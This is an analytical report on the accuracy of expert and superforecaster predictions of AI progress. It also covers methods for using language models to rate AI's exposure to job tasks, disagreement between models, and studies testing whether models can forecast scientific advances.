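In the 2022 tournament, both groups thought the progress AI later made was unlikely. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the outcome.

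| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Better language models caused all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The superforecasters had also been slow to notice recent progress. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in July 2022, while that stage was under way.

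Raising every forecast in the same tournament would have made some of them less accurate, because participants expected much faster progress in climate technology than occurred. Experts predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, while experts had predicted 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

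### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The AI Digest survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, most of them recruited through social media and the site's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they were unusually optimistic about the pace of progress.

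Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The last column shows how often the outcome fell within the interval.

| Question | Value in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
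| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The intervals were about as reliable as they should have been for the five benchmarks, but clearly less reliable for revenue. However, only about a third of those who answered the revenue question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

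A few of the scores are less reliable than they look. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its first and last scores come from partly different tests. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven tasks, and testers hadn't run some of the strongest models on it.

The respondents' written reasons help to explain the errors. On Cybench, some said only that the tasks looked hard and did not extrapolate the trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected developers to optimise for the popular benchmark and bring scores close to its limit. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible and is puzzled that the score stopped near 81%, since the many models it has tested have together solved 87% of the tasks.

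Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both ratings rose. They gave only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Epoch AI counts that rating as having risen too. In May 2025 the organisers had planned to leave this question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system.

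### LEAP and the forecasts for 2026

Some of LEAP's forecasts can now be checked, and in the early results experts have again underestimated progress. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

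The apparent error of five years comes from a test with only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four previous leaders had solved one each. A commenter pointed out that those leaders had solved three different problems between them. The standard error of a score near 33% is about 12 points on a test this small, too large to estimate the forecasting error precisely. Forecasters should still have expected larger jumps, because each additional problem solved added almost seven points.

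The forecasts of time horizons were little more accurate. All three groups in the 2026 survey predicted an 80% time horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that panellists had expected to take more than eight months appeared in under three weeks, though part of the jump came from METR adding a model that already existed.

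The outcome of the Millennium Prize question was more surprising. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a year after the experts answered. Spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, their 60% chance would have put about 4% on the first year.

Experts have slowly raised their estimates of how important AI will be. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants changed their answers by no more than one point.

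### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published predictions in Planned Obsolescence about five kinds of work that benchmarks rarely cover. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing an easier task of each kind by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. Cotra scored the predictions on 13 August, with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

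| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game or story game: not yet |
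| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: disputed |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, games and game design were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Several AI systems got perfect scores in the Olympiad. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but critics doubted that they could explain the results well enough to write the paper unaided.

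A rough calculation supports the estimate of overall speed. The probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they were spread evenly. Counting the probable and disputed cases as successes gives four, a third more than expected. But a difference of one success would put progress either exactly on schedule or two-thirds ahead. Cotra also acknowledges choosing tasks that were easy to describe, which tend to be easier for AI.

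Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but within weeks considered this too low. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra had gone higher because recent progress had been faster. By February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra gave less weight to that uncertain figure than to the model's results on 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

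Cotra's forecast of Epoch AI's general capability index has been nearly right. Cotra expected the index to rise by 15 points in 2026, close to its recent pace of 15.5 a year, and in November Epoch AI described the pace as 14 points a year. Cotra's forecast on another scale was far too low, although it covered many of the same models.

### Do experts always underestimate progress?

The early contests, the tournament and LEAP all suggest that experts tend to underestimate AI progress, but there are too many exceptions for an assessor to raise every expert forecast.

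Cotra finished third in the AI Digest survey for 2025 but overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and predicted only $17 billion of revenue. *AI 2027*, a fast-progress scenario, also overestimated early progress. The AI Futures Project compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events up to the end of 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Part of the shortfall came from the scenario's starting point, which overstated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025.

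Company leaders and other prominent figures have made bolder predictions that turned out wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September 2026 and judged that four had failed. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth prediction, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. The site is anonymous and chooses the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be extreme, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate experts are in general.

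Forecasting errors differ between domains. The AI researchers Grace surveyed in 2016 made reasonably accurate forecasts overall, but language and programming advanced faster than they expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly. Since then, forecasters have most often underestimated progress in mathematics, although those who had just seen o3's result overestimated progress on FrontierMath. Forecasters have also underestimated progress in hacking, and have both overestimated and underestimated progress in software.

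Data scalability explains some of this, since a computer can check mathematics and hacking far more easily than it can check work with physical objects or other people. But a computer can also score games, and researchers in 2016 still expected faster progress on them than occurred. Forecasters also underestimated how much models would help novices in biology, even though laboratory work is hard to check automatically.

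The type of forecaster matters less than it once did. In 2022, experts gave higher probabilities to AI progress than superforecasters did. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts still gave a median 20% probability to a threefold acceleration in effective compute growth by 2029, compared with 8% from superforecasters. But in LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters predicted an earlier date than experts for 8-hour tasks. Only the public still expected much slower progress, with a median of 2037.

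The AI Digest respondents beat the 2022 tournament, but they had a much easier task, since most looked about a year ahead and had seen ChatGPT and its successors. Their better results therefore don't show that expecting rapid progress made them more accurate. Within the survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than the rest, though the difference could be chance.

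Accuracy depended more clearly on the kind of question. Benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, but respondents expected only about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern. They could forecast scores by extending past trends, while revenue depended on how quickly businesses adopted AI and public concern depended on what else worried people. An assessor can therefore put some trust in experts' forecasts of next year's scores, but their accuracy on scores isn't evidence that they can forecast jobs, sales or politics.

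### One year and ten years

The AI Futures Project notes that the 2025 respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level machines was 2030. It says this would "naively" suggest that they are on track for that date. The caution is justified because a good one-year record leaves most of a ten-year forecast untested.

One reason is that small errors in a rate accumulate. Suppose the time horizon doubles every five months, but an expert believes it doubles every six. After one year, the true horizon is 1.3 times the forecast, a difference within METR's measurement error. After ten years, the horizon has doubled 24 times instead of 20 and is 16 times the forecast.

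A one-year forecast also concerns models that run mostly on existing hardware and use known methods. Over ten years, the outcome depends on investment, power supplies and inventions that nobody can yet observe. The experts who missed the effect of reasoning models were forecasting only two or three years ahead.

People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects rapid automation, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that automation will take decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks reflect progress towards machines that can do every job. Even if both predicted every benchmark correctly for several years, that might not settle which of them is right.

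The 2022 tournament provides the only direct test so far. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy gave no guidance about whose long-term view to trust. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

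## Setting up a language model as an assessor

The AI Digest survey took seven weeks to collect forecasts on five benchmarks and a few other quantities, whereas a language model can answer thousands of questions in hours. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, three economists had models from three companies rate all 19,281 job tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. One model finished in about two hours. The main run produced nearly six million judgements and cost $520, less than a hundredth of a cent per judgement.

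*Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024), an early study in which models rated their own ability to do about 19,000 tasks, gives two more reasons for using models as assessors. A model can include an explanation with every score, and other researchers can rerun the same prompts and compare the results. However, one flaw in a prompt affects thousands of ratings.

### The procedure

Setting up a model as an assessor takes seven steps:

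1. Write a rubric that defines every level or number on the scale. Two raters can apply "saves a competent worker at least 25% of the time" in the same way, which they can't do with "helps a lot".
2. Describe the AI system to be judged and supply dated evidence, such as recent benchmark scores. Without it, the model relies on what it learned before its knowledge cutoff.
3. Give the full text of each task and a few anchors, which are examples with known ratings from easy to hard.
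4. Ask for a number or a set of probabilities, with a short reason.
5. Put the same prompt to several models from different companies and generations.
6. Repeat some of the runs, with the same prompt and with a reworded one.
7. Have people rate a random sample of the items without seeing the models' answers.

A vague description of the AI system can make the ratings impossible to interpret. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) asked GPT-4o whether "AGI (e.g., large language models like GPT-4)" could perform each task without a person. A rater might well answer yes for artificial general intelligence and no for GPT-4, and the score doesn't show which of the two GPT-4o was rating.

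*BRIDGE* (2026) has a better prompt layout for numerical questions. Its prompts asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an expert would need for a task. They gave background information, the full task and anchors across the range of difficulty, and required a single number with a structured justification. Such estimates could help with time horizons, since METR lacked measured human times for most of its longest tasks. When a benchmark describes a task in only a sentence or two, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has the model first write an analysis of the skills the task requires.

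Some researchers also ask the model to play a role. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), the prompt for the AI researcher role includes an instruction to allow 12 to 24 months for research to reach products, and the prompt for the human-resources manager role includes one to cap implausible year-to-year jumps. Such instructions partly determine the answer, because a model that has to cap large jumps can't report rapid progress even when the evidence supports it. When one model plays all five roles, they also share the same training and the same gaps in knowledge.

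### Rating stages of capability

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* prompts a model with descriptions of four stages of AI, listing what systems at each stage can and cannot do. The prompts contain no dates, and the economists matched the stages to dates separately.

| Stage | First widely available | Common at work | Average exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine learning before generative AI | – | – | 12 |
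| 2. Chatbots | November 2022 | March 2023 | 27 |
| 3. Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | 36 |
| 4. AI agents | May 2025 | January 2026 | 45 |

This design separates what a certain kind of system could do from when it will exist. A language model may be a reasonable judge of whether an agent that can use software could enter data into a tax program, but judging when such agents will arrive requires knowledge of investment, chips and research. To look ahead, an assessor can add a description of a fifth stage, rerun the ratings, and take the stage's arrival date from a trend line or a panel of forecasters.

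Each rating starts from small pieces of work. Claude Haiku 4.5 split every task into subtasks, about five on average, and estimated each one's share of the working time. It then rated all 99,157 subtasks at every stage, as did GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models estimated the percentage of working time saved, decided whether AI would produce professional-quality work unaided, and decided whether people kept an advantage, for example because the law requires a human signature. Weighting the answers by time gives three percentages for the whole task, which combine into one score:

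exposure = (time saved + independent completion + 100 − human advantage) / 3

One of the tasks is preparing a tax return. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that stage 4 agents could save 55.1% of the time it takes. It also judged that they could complete four of the six subtasks alone, which make up 80% of the time. People kept an advantage in the other two, talking to the client and authorising the return, which make up the remaining 20%. The score is therefore (55.1 + 80 + 100 − 20) / 3 = 71.7.

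| Stage | Time saved | Independent completion | Human advantage | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1 | 0 | 80 | 14 |
| 2 | 37.8 | 0 | 80 | 19 |
| 3 | 48.1 | 0 | 20 | 43 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 80 | 20 | 72 |

Time saved rises steadily, while the two large jumps in exposure come from changes in yes-or-no answers. Calculating the client's taxable income accounts for a quarter of the time, so changing one yes-or-no answer for that subtask moves the overall score by more than eight points.

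The description of each stage also affects the result. Under the stage 3 description, a person must frame the task and evaluate the output, so it isn't surprising that Claude found nothing a reasoning model could complete alone. The 29-point jump to stage 4 comes almost entirely from removing that requirement. For a future stage that nobody has observed, the score would depend even more on what the writer chose to include in the description.

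The economists asked the models again when an answer was incomplete, and they recalculated every total because the models made arithmetic errors. They also required that ratings never show AI getting worse from one stage to the next. The prompts include this rule, and the software replaces any rating that breaks it with the rating from the previous stage.

Carrying the highest score forward from stage to stage makes sense when the stages are cumulative, but it can make noise look like progress. Suppose AI could save 30% of the time on a task at every stage, and a model's independent estimates average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. With the highest estimate carried forward, the average score is 30% at stage 1 and about 40% at stage 4. The real effect is probably smaller because the model rates all four stages in one answer, but anyone using such scores to measure a rate should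 also calculate it without carrying scores forward.

The choice of dates adds some uncertainty to the rate. Average exposure rose 18 points between chatbots and agents, which is 7.2 points a year measured between release dates and 6.4 measured between the dates they came into common use at work. These scores also allow for cost, regulation and employers' readiness. Ratings of the technology alone were about 12 points higher at stage 4 across all tasks, and are better for projecting capability.

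*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) makes the reasoning easier to inspect. It simulates a worker using a chatbot and lists each step of the task, how long the step normally takes and how much time the chatbot saves. By this measure, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of American occupations. A reader who doubts a figure can find the step it came from, although a language model also supplies the normal working times.

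### How much the models disagree

The three models in the stage study ranked tasks similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 at stage 4. They agreed less about the change from stage 1 to stage 4, which matters most to a forecaster because it determines the rate of progress. On this change, each model's correlation with the other two averaged 0.76 to 0.80. GPT gave the highest average score at stage 1 and the lowest at stage 4, while Claude did the reverse.

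The choice of models also affects the level of the scores. The economists ran DeepSeek V4 Flash for comparison, and it gave an average stage 4 score of 27, while the other three models gave 41 to 47. They left it out of the final score for that reason. Including it would have lowered the average from about 44 to 40. The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because the economists also chose the GPT and Gemini models partly for their agreement with Claude in a pilot.

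Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, studied this disagreement directly. They took 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents, in each of 25 groups of British occupations, which makes 1,100 combinations. Nine models from three vendors gave probabilities for four levels of exposure. At the lowest level, AI doesn't reduce the time by at least 25%. At the others, it does so through a chatbot alone, through a language model connected to other software, or through image recognition. The index counts the last two at half weight:

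exposure = P(chatbot alone) + 0.5 × [P(other software) + P(images)]

If a model assigns probabilities of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% to the four levels in that order, the exposure is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. Asking for probabilities allows the assessment to reflect uncertainty about a broad activity such as problem solving, some parts of which may suit AI better than others.

The researchers then weighted the activities by how important workers rated them in their own jobs. The models ranked work by exposure in mostly similar orders, with rank correlations between pairs of 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of British jobs rated highly exposed, with a score above 0.5, was under 0.1% using one model's scores and 38% using another's.

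The models' average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, a difference that matters a great deal for projections with a threshold. If average exposure rose by 0.05 a year, it would reach 0.5 in a little over four years from the lower figure and in less than ten months from the higher one. A forecaster who needs an accurate level should therefore tie the scale to real results, such as those on tasks that AI systems have attempted.

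Henseke and colleagues also measured which parts of the set-up cause disagreement. A value of 1 in this table means the ranking stays the same when one part changes.

| What changes | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Vendor | 0.756 |
| Model version, Google | 0.745 |

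Running one model repeatedly addresses only the variation between its runs, which is the smallest source of disagreement. Switching between versions of Google's Gemini changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model, so a panel with only the newest model from each company would miss much of the variation. Anyone who plans to repeat the ratings later should record the exact version of each model, because a change of rater can otherwise look like progress in AI.

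Disagreement between models may not affect a study's conclusion. The researchers repeated their analyses of the British labour market with each model's ratings. Each time, they estimated that hourly pay in more exposed occupations fell by about 2% relative to less exposed ones after 2022. Disagreement between models accounted for only about 5% of the statistical uncertainty.

For job adverts, all nine sets of ratings at first showed that new adverts had fallen more in exposed occupations. Once the researchers allowed for how easily people could do each job from home, seven sets showed a significant rise, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed almost no change. Disagreement between models then accounted for 98% of the uncertainty. A researcher using a single model could have published either result without knowing that it depended on the choice of model. Researchers should therefore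 calculate the projection separately from each model's ratings and report the range as well as the average.

### From ratings to yearly rates

Both studies rate what AI can do at a given stage or at present. Searches up to December 2026 found no published projection in which language models assign a yearly rate of progress to each capability domain, so there are no established prompts or checks to copy.

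Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, come fairly close, with exposure scores for 236 occupations up to 2030. However, they keep their measure of AI capability fixed, and all the growth in the scores comes from an S-curve for how fast businesses adopt AI, which they calibrated themselves. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the curve raises every occupation's score by the same proportion, about 52%, between 2025 and 2030, so the projections can't be used to tell whether AI will improve faster in one kind of work than in another.

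Someone who wants yearly rates from a language model could adapt the survey methods from the previous section. The prompt would include a definition of the domain, several dated scores, and a request for low, middle and high estimates of the score at two future dates. Having two dates would show whether the projected rate changes over time. The evidence so far concerns judgements about the present, so it doesn't establish whether these projections are reliable.

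### Agreement with people

On some questions, models rate about as well as people do. GPT-4o's ratings of ADeLe's test questions closely matched the human consensus. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, found similar agreement when a model scored job tasks by how far they involve producing work, such as writing a report, rather than judging it. For comparison, four people scored a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing the model's scores.

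The people disagreed by an average of 24 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.52. The model's score had a correlation of 0.81 with their average. Gan also left out each person in turn and compared that person and the model with the average of the other three. The model's correlation with that average was higher every time, at 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for the people.

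This supports using several human raters for the comparison sample. Even perfect scores would correlate at only about 0.89 with the average of these four people, because their average still contains errors. A good model could look poor if it were compared with only one human rater. But Gan's raters judged what a task involves, and judging whether AI could do the task is probably harder.

The evidence on that question is weaker. Henseke and colleagues cite a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 66% of judgements about which work activities language models could speed up. Henseke's own index correlated at 0.76 with the human ratings from that study and at 0.75 with GPT-4's. If models agreed with each other mainly because they shared quirks that people lack, the index should have matched GPT-4's ratings better than the human ratings.

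Comparisons with experts can also depend on which experts take part. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a model playing cybersecurity experts agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts. People can also share a model's mistakes about AI. For judgements about present-day AI, a stronger test is to run the AI system on a sample of tasks and have workers judge the output, as the MIT economists did for office work, and then compare the predicted success rates with the real ones.

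### Why agreement is not accuracy

Henseke and colleagues divide each rating into four parts: the true value, an error shared by all the models, an error typical of one model, and an error specific to that model's rating of that item. Averaging over many models reduces the last two but not the shared error. Models may share errors because they learned from the same public discussion of AI. If that discussion exaggerates what AI can do in law, all nine models may agree with one another and still rate legal work too high.

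In the stage study, for example, the economists repeated the ratings without splitting the tasks into subtasks. The models agreed with one another at least as well as before, and Gemini reproduced its own ratings slightly more closely on a repeat run. But Claude's average score at stage 4 fell from 47 to 33. Good agreement within each method didn't show which level was right, if either was.

A simple formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Suppose n models have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times the variance for one model. With independent errors it would be 1/n, so the panel is worth this many independent raters:

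effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine models whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent raters. If each model is typically wrong by 10 points, their average is wrong by about 8, compared with 3.3 if the errors were independent. Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. Adding a model with different weaknesses would help much more than adding another similar one.

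The ρ in this formula is the correlation between errors. Neither rating study measured it, because neither had correct answers to compare the ratings with. The correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between ratings can't be used instead. Two models may agree because both are right, so their ratings can correlate highly even if their errors are independent.

Gan's results allow a rough estimate if the human consensus counts as correct. After allowing for the errors of the four people, Gan put the correlation between the model's score and the consensus at about 0.91. This means that 0.91², or 83%, of the variation in the scores matches the consensus and 17% does not. In a separate sample of 500 tasks, two other model raters had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and their average had a correlation of 0.92 with the original score. If all of them matched the human consensus equally well, the correlation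 between their errors would be

ρ = (correlation between ratings − 0.83) / 0.17

or roughly 0.55 to 0.95. Nine models with errors this similar would be worth between 1.05 and 1.7 independent raters. The estimate combines two samples and concerns what tasks involve, so the figure for judgements of AI capability could be quite different. Still, an assessor who treats nine models as nine independent opinions will probably report far too narrow a range.

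## How language models go wrong about future progress

A language model can learn from its training data how well today's chatbots draft letters, but not which advances will come after its knowledge cutoff. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict such advances in eight fields of science.

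### The CUSP study

Wu and colleagues collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and named the collection CUSP. Most came from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, while the AI advances came from lists of popular papers and from benchmark leaderboards. Language models turned the papers' abstracts into 17,429 questions of four kinds:

- **Whether:** will a method achieve a certain result by a certain date? Many questions also have an altered version, which asks for a slightly better result than the real one or adds a condition that it didn't meet.
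- **How:** which of four technical approaches will achieve the result?
- **Design:** what approach would you propose? Another language model marks the answer out of 10.
- **When:** in which month will the result appear?

Six models answered without access to the web. The table covers only advances from after each model's knowledge cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Whether (chance 50%) | How (chance 25%) | Design | Average date error |
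|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 4.9 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 35.9 months late |

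The models did best at predicting how an advance would happen. GPT-5.4's accuracy was only about four points lower for advances after its cutoff than for those before it, so it wasn't simply remembering the answers. But the models only had to pick the right approach from a list, which is easier than thinking of it. When GPT-5.4 had to propose an approach itself, it scored only 3.3 out of 10 for matching the method that worked.

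Models scored near chance when asked whether an advance would happen, but the questions were unusually hard. One asked whether a material one micrometre thick would achieve about 70 decibels of electromagnetic shielding, which it did. The altered version asked about 75 decibels. A forecaster who thinks both results likely, or both unlikely, gets one right and one wrong, and scores 50%. In a sample of 500 advances, GPT-5.4 reached only 60% even when it could search the web for the published results. The low scores show that models can't place a future result within a narrow range, as predicting a benchmark score requires, but models may still be able to tell a feasible advance from an impossible one.

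For AI advances, the six models chose the right approach 54% of the time, compared with 64% in biology, and were right about whether an advance would happen 50% of the time on average. They scored 64% on the subset of those latter questions about AI benchmarks, but this was the highest score among many AI topics and came from only about 59 questions, so luck probably contributed.

Their dates were more accurate for AI than for any other field. The study scores each date as

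date score = e^(−0.1 × months of error)

so an exact answer scores 1 and an answer ten months out scores 0.37. The models averaged 0.46 for AI, equivalent to being about eight months out every time. In the other fields they averaged 0.19 to 0.29, equivalent to 12 to 17 months. These averages include advances from before the models' cutoffs.

Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 AI advances. The people were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and did better on how and when it would happen. However, the people answered after many of the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but they may have half-remembered others. GPT-4o is also much weaker than the models of late 2026.

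### Are the predicted dates really too late?

All six models gave dates that were too late on average, and Wu and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards caution. But every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026. The collection omits advances that seemed equally likely in 2025 but still haven't happened, and the models' dates for those might have been too early.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that at the end of August 2025 there were 1,000 possible advances, each with the same constant chance of happening every month and a 50% chance of happening within a year. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gives August 2026 as the middle estimate for all of them. By the end of March 2026, seven months later, about 333 have happened. With a monthly rate λ of ln 2 / 12, or 0.058, their average waiting time is

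1/λ − 7 / (e^(7λ) − 1) = 17.3 − 14.0 = 3.3 months

A researcher who collects only those 333 will find that the forecasts were 8.7 months too late on average, even though they were exactly right for the whole group.

GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025, its average predicted date was August 2026, and its average error was 9.5 months. A forecaster with no bias could have produced nearly the same result, so CUSP can't show whether models expect progress too late. GPT-5.4 still wasn't a good forecaster, since nearly half of its dates were off by more than two years.

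The same effect makes some models look more accurate, and some fields more predictable, than they are. Llama 3.3 had the smallest average error, but many of its answers clustered around mid-2025, which happens to be near the middle of the period the collection covers. AI may also look more predictable than chemistry partly because models expect shorter waits in AI, which limits how late their predictions can be.

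Wu and colleagues give one example of a question asked in advance. In April 2026, when the best score on a version of OSWorld was 79.6%, they asked the models when it would reach 83%. All six gave dates after May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. Asking in advance doesn't avoid the problem, because the first questions to be answered are always those where progress came early. A fair test would fix a list of possible advances, wait, and count the ones that still haven't happened. If a model's median estimates are unbiased, about half of the advances should happen by the dates it gave.

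### Predicting scores and experiments

To estimate a rate of progress, a forecaster can ask a language model to predict scores at several dates, as Wu and colleagues did for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. The best score without tools was 56.8% in April 2026. GPT-5.4 predicted 63% for October 2026, 72% for April 2027 and 74% for October 2027. In log-odds, those are gains of 0.26, 0.41 and 0.10 over successive half-years, so the implied rate rises by more than half and then falls by three-quarters. DeepSeek R1 predicted 59%, 64% and 62% for the same dates. The drop from 64% to 62% is impossible because the best score to date can't fall. A forecaster can catch such errors by asking for all the dates in one prompt and checking the rates they imply.

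Models are better at judging which of two tests is harder than at predicting the score on either. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers wrote a description of each test, without its name or results, and asked other models to predict the score. GPT-5's predictions were off by about 15 percentage points on average, while guessing the average score every time would have been off by 21 to 23 points. Mertens and colleagues measured gains of 8 to 10 points a year on office tasks, so an error of 15 points on those tasks would equal at least a year and a half of progress.

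In a second test, Park and colleagues compared a model's scores on parts of the same benchmark, with the model run the same way on each. GPT-5 ranked them correctly well over half the time, and more often when the real scores were far apart. In its largest errors, it often predicted a score too close to what random guessing would give, or underestimated how small mistakes add up over several steps of reasoning. Seven doctoral students who tried 140 of the predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, and GPT-5 did better on the same 140.

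These results support using a model to sort tasks by difficulty and taking the numbers from real tests. They are weaker evidence about rates of progress, because later models won't necessarily improve slowly on tasks that are hard for GPT-4o.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on a question closer to the causes of progress. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, half meant to improve the result and half to worsen it. The researchers ran the experiments and asked five models to predict each new score from the code and the proposed change. They got usable results for 269 changes and measured each one relative to the typical spread of results on its task.

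| Model | Right direction | Variation explained (R²) | Slope of predicted against actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

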